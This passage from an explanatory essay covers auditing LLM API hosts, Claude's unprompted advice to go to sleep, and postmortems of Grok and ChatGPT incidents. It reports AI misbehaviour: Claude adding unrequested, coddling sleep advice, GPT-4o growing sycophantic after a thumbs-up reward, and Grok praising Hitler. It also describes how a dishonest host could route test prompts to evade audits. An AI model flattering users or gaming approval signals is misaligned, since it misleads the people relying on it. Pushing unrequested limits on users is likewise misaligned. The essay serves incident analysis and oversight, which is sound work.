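If two replies from the same source match in 12 places on average, and two from different sources match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It should be near zero if the sources are identical. To judge whether chance could explain a distance of 6, software can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is at least that large.

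With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a changed model about three times in four. The changes included watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one host's version of one model) from nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the Llama weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

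In May 2025, Guzdial argued that changing Grok's weights would affect its replies only to relevant questions. An experiment by Gao and colleagues bears on this argument. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming data, then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test could distinguish it from the original more than half the time. A change to the weights can therefore alter replies on subjects far from the training data, though the experiment doesn't show that it would insert programming into them.

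Later work adapted the idea to other situations:

- *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples from one API at different times, which suits closed models because nobody needs a trusted copy. The method can also detect text that someone has covertly added to the prompt.
- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the host. It ranks that reply among many from the trusted copy, and if the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom.
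- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. These can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, supplied them.
- *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three unofficial resellers. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions.

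A pass is weak evidence that a host is serving the model it claims to serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as a guarantee, because the test covers only the prompts that someone tried. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest host could recognize test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix the real model's replies with a cheaper one's. New methods were still appearing in October 2026, when *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposed a low-cost test for relays, services that pass requests on to someone else's model.

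A difference between two endpoints is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish the cause of a topic fixation. A host that stores the weights less precisely will fail the test even if it never mentions lighthouses. The test can also miss a host whose prompt adds lighthouses to 1% of replies, because 250 replies will contain only two or three that mention them. Once the topic is known, counting the replies that mention it is simpler and more sensitive.

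### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of these complaints on Reddit, going back months. One user was told to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another often got the advice at about 8:30 in the morning, with a promise to pick things up again "in the morning".

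Hundreds of complaints don't show how often the chatbot gives sleep advice, and some of the advice may have been reasonable, such as when a user mentioned having been awake for twenty hours. The first step would be to count sleep advice only in conversations where the user hadn't mentioned the hour or being tired, and to compare the rate with that of earlier models. Anthropic hasn't published such a count.

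The company's best-known comment is a post by a staff member, Sam McAllister, who called the behavior a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. According to Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*, he added that Claude often told him to sleep in the daytime and could be "too coddling at times". His hope of fixing it in future models suggests he thought the cause was in the weights, since a company can correct a prompt the same day. But he described no tests, so his post doesn't establish the cause.

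Outsiders have proposed several explanations, none of them tested in public.

**Training.** Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may be repeating phrases that appear in its training data for similar situations. Training Claude to be caring could also have caused the repetition. Gadget Review presents the repetition as a side effect of safety training, but McAllister doesn't say that in the remarks it quotes.

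Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that hidden instructions in the system prompt were responsible. The published prompts offer limited support for this. Neither the January version in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) nor the April version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) mentions sleep, though both ask for consistent care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing", which a model might take too far. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) has a more suspicious passage, which instructs Claude not to encourage "continued engagement". But that prompt dates from June, after the complaints began, and the January and April prompts don't contain the passage. The unpublished versions for chats with web search on could still contain something relevant.

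**Long-conversation reminders.** Anthropic may add a reminder in long conversations to help Claude keep to its instructions, so the reminder could explain complaints about long sessions. *The Long Conversation Problem*, a hostile opinion piece by Fitzgerald, quotes passages that users saw in Claude's displayed reasoning. They cover flattery, critical evaluation of ideas, and signs of mania or psychosis, but not sleep. Anthropic revised its public description of the reminder in January 2026, so the wording may have changed by that spring. An instruction to watch for signs of illness might still lead a model to bring up a user's rest.

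The reminders may also have caused a small fixation. Fitzgerald quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. The user may have raised the subject first, but text injected into many long conversations could produce this pattern.

**Context length.** Derikiants also suggested that a model may start to use closing phrases such as "good night" when a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can handle. If so, the advice should become more common as conversations approach that limit.

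Two popular theories are that Anthropic wanted to save computing power and that it wanted to look after its users. Anthropic would have to act on either motive through one of the layers, so neither theory is an alternative to the explanations above. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely.

Ordinary logs can't easily show whether the reminder or the length of the conversation causes the sleep advice, because the reminder appears only in long conversations. An experiment can test this by adding the reminder to short conversations and leaving it out of long ones. "Yes" in this table means the explanation predicts sleep advice above the normal rate.

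| Replay | Training alone | System prompt | Reminder | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, nothing added | yes | no | no | no |
| Short, with the system prompt | yes | yes | no | no |
| Short, with the reminder | yes | no | yes | no |
| Long, nothing added | yes | no | no | yes |

If none of the four replays produces the advice, the cause may be a combination, and engineers should try the other four arrangements of length, prompt and reminder. They should also run all eight on an older Claude model that doesn't have the habit. If long conversations produce the advice only on the newer model, length triggers it but the tendency is in the weights. Using 299 different conversations for each arrangement on each model takes 4,784 replays, and gives a 95% chance of seeing the advice at least once in any one arrangement that produces it 1% of the time.

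Anthropic could do this with its logs and the exact text of its reminders. Outsiders could do a rougher version through the API, since Opus 4.7 was still available in November 2026 and its April prompt is public. Most of the cost would come from long conversations. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, 299 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $240.

On present evidence, the weights are the most likely source, mainly because of McAllister's remark and because the published prompts contain no instruction about sleep. The wrong time of day may have a separate cause. If software fills in the system prompt's date and time only when a conversation begins, a chat opened at 11 p.m. will still show that time when the user returns at 8:30 the next morning. Replaying the morning message with the old time, the correct time and no time at all would show whether the outdated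 time is causing the chatbot to suggest sleep in the morning.

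## Blameless postmortems and what the companies published

After engineers trace a topic fixation to a line in the prompt, they still have to find out why someone could add the line and why nobody stopped it. Many software companies do this in a postmortem, a written review of an incident. In a blameless postmortem, the writers ask how the system allowed the failure rather than whom to punish.

### Why leave out the blame

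John Allspaw explains how the online marketplace Etsy ran blameless postmortems in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident could describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they had expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events.

Allspaw's reason is that engineers who expect a reprimand leave out details, so managers learn less about how people really work. The weakness stays in place, and eventually someone else makes the same mistake.

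Suppose an engineer means to add a line about lighthouses to a test prompt but adds it to the live one, because the two files have almost the same name. If she expects to lose her job, she may say only that she made a mistake. The company then reminds everyone to be careful and leaves the file names unchanged. Allspaw would call this a "first story", in which human error is the cause. In the "second story", the error is an effect of weaknesses in the organization, here the confusing file names.

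Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up. A short postmortem for the lighthouse fault might contain the following.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Impact | For 26 hours, lighthouses appeared in 4% of replies to unrelated requests, up from 0.2% |
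| Timeline | Change live on Monday at 10:00; first complaint at 13:20; engineers alerted on Tuesday at 9:00; rollback at 12:00 |
| Detection | A customer complained, because no alarm covered topics |
| Contributing causes | Similar file names; one person could edit the live prompt; no test compared replies before and after the edit |
| Repairs and owners | Prompt team renames the files by Friday; platform team requires a second approval by the end of the month |

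Before Google shares a postmortem widely, senior engineers check whether the impact assessment is complete and the root cause is "sufficiently deep". Medrano (2022) reproduces the start of Google's model example, in which an imaginary Shakespeare search service fails for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The cause is exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak.

Google credits blameless postmortems with fewer outages. A companion workbook, in a chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, adds that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. Both claims rest on Google's experience, not on a comparison with similar teams that assign blame. The argument that people withhold information when they fear blame is still persuasive, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

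### Negligence, sabotage and powerful people

Google's version of the blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption is sometimes false. In May 2025 xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process, and assuming good faith in such a case might excuse sabotage. It might also excuse negligence, such as an engineer switching off the same safety check for the third time.

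One reply is that the company can handle discipline separately. The postmortem records that someone with access to the live prompt skipped the review, and explains why the software allowed it. Security or personnel staff decide whether that person broke a rule. In a case of sabotage, the investigation loses little information if the person fears discipline, because a saboteur would be unlikely to give an honest account anyway, and the best evidence is in the access logs.

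Negligence is harder to separate, since the engineer's own account may be the main evidence. If managers can use that account in a disciplinary hearing, engineers will soon write less, so the company has to decide beforehand what managers may use. Allspaw largely lets the engineers who do the work decide which behavior is unacceptable. That seems reasonable when an engineer misreads a dashboard, but less so when a prompt serves the political interests of the company's owner.

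The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns against a culture in which people avoid mentioning mistakes. A reader commenting there makes an exception for malicious intent, but adds that malice often has systemic causes too.

Leaving out names can also protect powerful people. If an executive orders a bad change, writing only that "a prompt change bypassed review" avoids blame but isn't useful. The postmortem can omit the name and still state the person's role, which matters because an executive's ability to overrule reviewers is a weakness the company could fix.

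### "An employee did it": Grok in February 2025

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It kept a subject out of Grok's answers, the reverse of a topic fixation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who thought it would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin added that this person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

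He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". He was partly right, because users could see the prompt and their complaints led to a quick fix. (The prompt also told Grok not to display it. According to The Decoder (2025), Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.) But nothing inside xAI had stopped the change, and the employee's previous job doesn't explain how it went live. In a post he later deleted, quoted by Willison, Babuschkin told a critic that they were "over-indexing" on the employee's change.

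Rewritten as contributing causes, the finding suggests repairs that go beyond reversing the edit.

| Contributing cause | Basis | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok was embarrassing xAI with answers about Musk, and the company had patched another such answer the week before | Nolan's report | A set procedure for embarrassing answers, with a second opinion |
| One person could change the live prompt alone | Babuschkin's account | Software that rejects unapproved prompts |
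| The employee thought the line would help | Babuschkin's account; their reasons are unknown | Ask the employee, then write a rule about instructions that favor named people |
| Someone new to the company's norms had this access | Inference from the remark about culture | Training before access |
| Users found the line before xAI acted | Babuschkin's account | An internal alert whenever the live prompt changes |

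Less than three months later, another unapproved edit produced the replies about South Africa. DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noted that this was xAI's second "lone wolf" explanation. xAI had a review process by then, but someone could still get around it. Software that enforced the process might have prevented the second incident, unless the person responsible had the authority to switch it off.

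After the May incident, xAI publicly promised additional checks but named no owner or deadline for them. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, lawmakers asked which checks xAI had put in place.

### "The model did it": ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The company's first post about it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's second, longer post to a good outage postmortem.

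According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

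The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well in the trial by flattering users. No evaluation before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

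A finding that the model became sycophantic in training would have been true and would have put the fault in the right layer, but it would have left out the staff's choice of reward and the decision to overrule the testers, both of which led to repairs. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. The GPT-5 system card that August included sycophancy scores, which are public evidence of at least one repair.

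OpenAI's account of the mechanism is less certain. The company called it an "early assessment" and published no measurements. Training the same update without the new reward would test the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The only public explanation for Claude telling users to go to sleep seems to be an employee's remark calling it a character tic, which attributes the behavior to the model. Anthropic hasn't explained what in training produced the habit or why tests missed it.

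Calling the problem "a bug", as xAI did when it answered members of Congress about Grok's antisemitic posts, can end an inquiry in the same way. In the passages that Jewish Insider quotes, the company doesn't explain why a few blunt instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. Representative Tom Suozzi, who had helped lead the inquiry, still said he was encouraged by such a thorough response.

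### Six accounts compared

| Incident | Timeline | Named mechanism | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | No times, only a prompt reversal | A line that an employee added | None from xAI, though users had seen the line |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Release and rollback by day | Training changes that together weakened the main reward | A description without figures |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Time of the change | An unauthorized prompt edit | None |
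| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Start and shutdown by the hour or minute | Old instructions that a code update restored | The instructions, and ablations without figures |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Start and end dates of all three changes | A setting, a bug and a prompt line | A 3% drop linked to the prompt line |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 and 2026 | By month and model release | A reward for a playful personality | Word rates and an audit of the reward |

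| Incident | Why tests missed it | Repairs | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | No second person approved the edit | Reversal | The line, while it was visible |
| ChatGPT's flattery | No test for sycophancy, and users liked the update | New tests, and more weight for testers' doubts | Later sycophancy scores and release notes |
| Grok and South Africa | Someone bypassed the review | Published prompts, stricter checks, a monitoring team | Later prompts, but not the edit |
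| Grok's antisemitic posts | No explanation | Deletion of the old text, a rebuilt system, more tests | The blamed text, but not how the code assembled it |
| Claude Code | Tests were too narrow, and the bug needed an idle session | Broader tests and gradual release | Program versions before and after the fixes |
| ChatGPT's goblins | The rise was gradual, and the first count seemed harmless | Removal of the reward and filtered training data | Word counts in new models' replies |

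The goblin account has the strongest evidence, and Anthropic gives the best explanation of why tests failed. Anthropic also states which program versions contained two of the fixes, 2.1.101 and 2.1.116. xAI's July account is much better than its May one but is still incomplete. xAI described the extensive tests it runs before connecting a new model to the bot, but the fault arrived in a code update. It also said it had simulated the threads behind the bad posts to confirm the repair, but gave no results.

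None of the six accounts gives the number of people the fault reached, an omission that would not satisfy Google's reviewers. None attributes the discovery to an automatic alarm either. Google lists a monitoring failure as reason enough to write a postmortem, even for an otherwise small incident.

The AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors and the press punish companies more harshly for explicit lies than for a lack of transparency. If so, companies have a reason to publish accurate statements, but a vague account is also safer for them than a detailed one that might contain a mistake.

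### Controls and the evidence for them

Quick rollback has the best evidence. Google describes an engineer whose thoroughly tested release took down a critical service. He rolled it back immediately, the outage lasted four minutes, and colleagues gave him two bonuses. Rollback also doesn't require a diagnosis. In July 2025, restoring the previous day's version of everything might have stopped Grok's antisemitic posts hours before xAI disabled the bot, and before anyone knew which instructions were causing them.

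Restoring an earlier model takes longer than restoring a prompt, and OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours. Rollback also works poorly for a habit that has grown over several releases. OpenAI could not have stopped its model from mentioning goblins by rolling back, because its previous models had the habit too.

Anthropic's experience also directly supports testing every prompt change with a broad set of evaluations, since its line-by-line ablations found a loss that several weeks of narrower tests had missed. The evidence for human review is mixed, since someone bypassed it at xAI and the Claude Code bug passed several reviews. Review is still worthwhile, but the software should block any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. It should also keep every old version so engineers can see what changed and restore an earlier prompt.

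Releasing a new prompt gradually reduces the number of replies a fault affects before it is detected. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day to unrelated requests, and a new prompt raises mentions of lighthouses from 0.2% to 4%. About 220 replies from each version are enough for a good chance of detecting the change. If 1% of users get the new prompt, it produces 220 replies in about half an hour, and around nine of them mention lighthouses. A full release would produce about 880 replies mentioning lighthouses in the same time.

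The calculation assumes someone is counting the right thing. OpenAI first tested its sycophantic update on a small group, and the test made the update look better than it was.

Topic-rate alarms are promising, but no company has published a test of one for this purpose. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's count of goblin mentions, which eventually led the company to the Nerdy personality. That count covered only words somebody had thought to include. An alarm for unexpected topics would have to track thousands of them. If it checked 10,000 topics every hour, and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, engineers would get ten false alarms an hour on average.

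Requiring both a fivefold rise and a rate of at least 0.1% would remove many of these. This rule would catch the lighthouses but miss the first measured rise in goblins, which was to 2.75 times the earlier rate. Detecting slow growth requires a fixed baseline. If two releases in a row each multiplied the rate by 2.75, the rate would reach about 7.6 times its original level, but a fivefold alarm that compared each release only with the one before it would not trigger.

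The case for logging rendered requests comes from July 2025, when Grok received instructions that did not appear in the main prompt file. None of the six accounts describes routinely comparing rendered requests before and after a software update. Full logs also contain users' private messages, so a company might keep the operator's text for years but the users' text only briefly.

The evidence for automatically publishing deployed prompts is mixed. Users caught the February change because the prompt was visible. According to IT-Online, xAI promised in May that the public could comment on "every prompt change", and the published history does show small edits, such as the addition Willison noticed of "even when asked" to an instruction about Grok's identity. But the text that xAI blamed in July was missing from that history, so publication would have to cover everything the software adds, not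 just the main file.

Even publishing prompts in full would not reveal a bias that a company had trained into the weights. DiResta wants companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. The AI Futures Project wants them to publish the document that describes the values they are training for. It also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, since an employee may be the only person who can reveal that the public prompt differs from the one in use.
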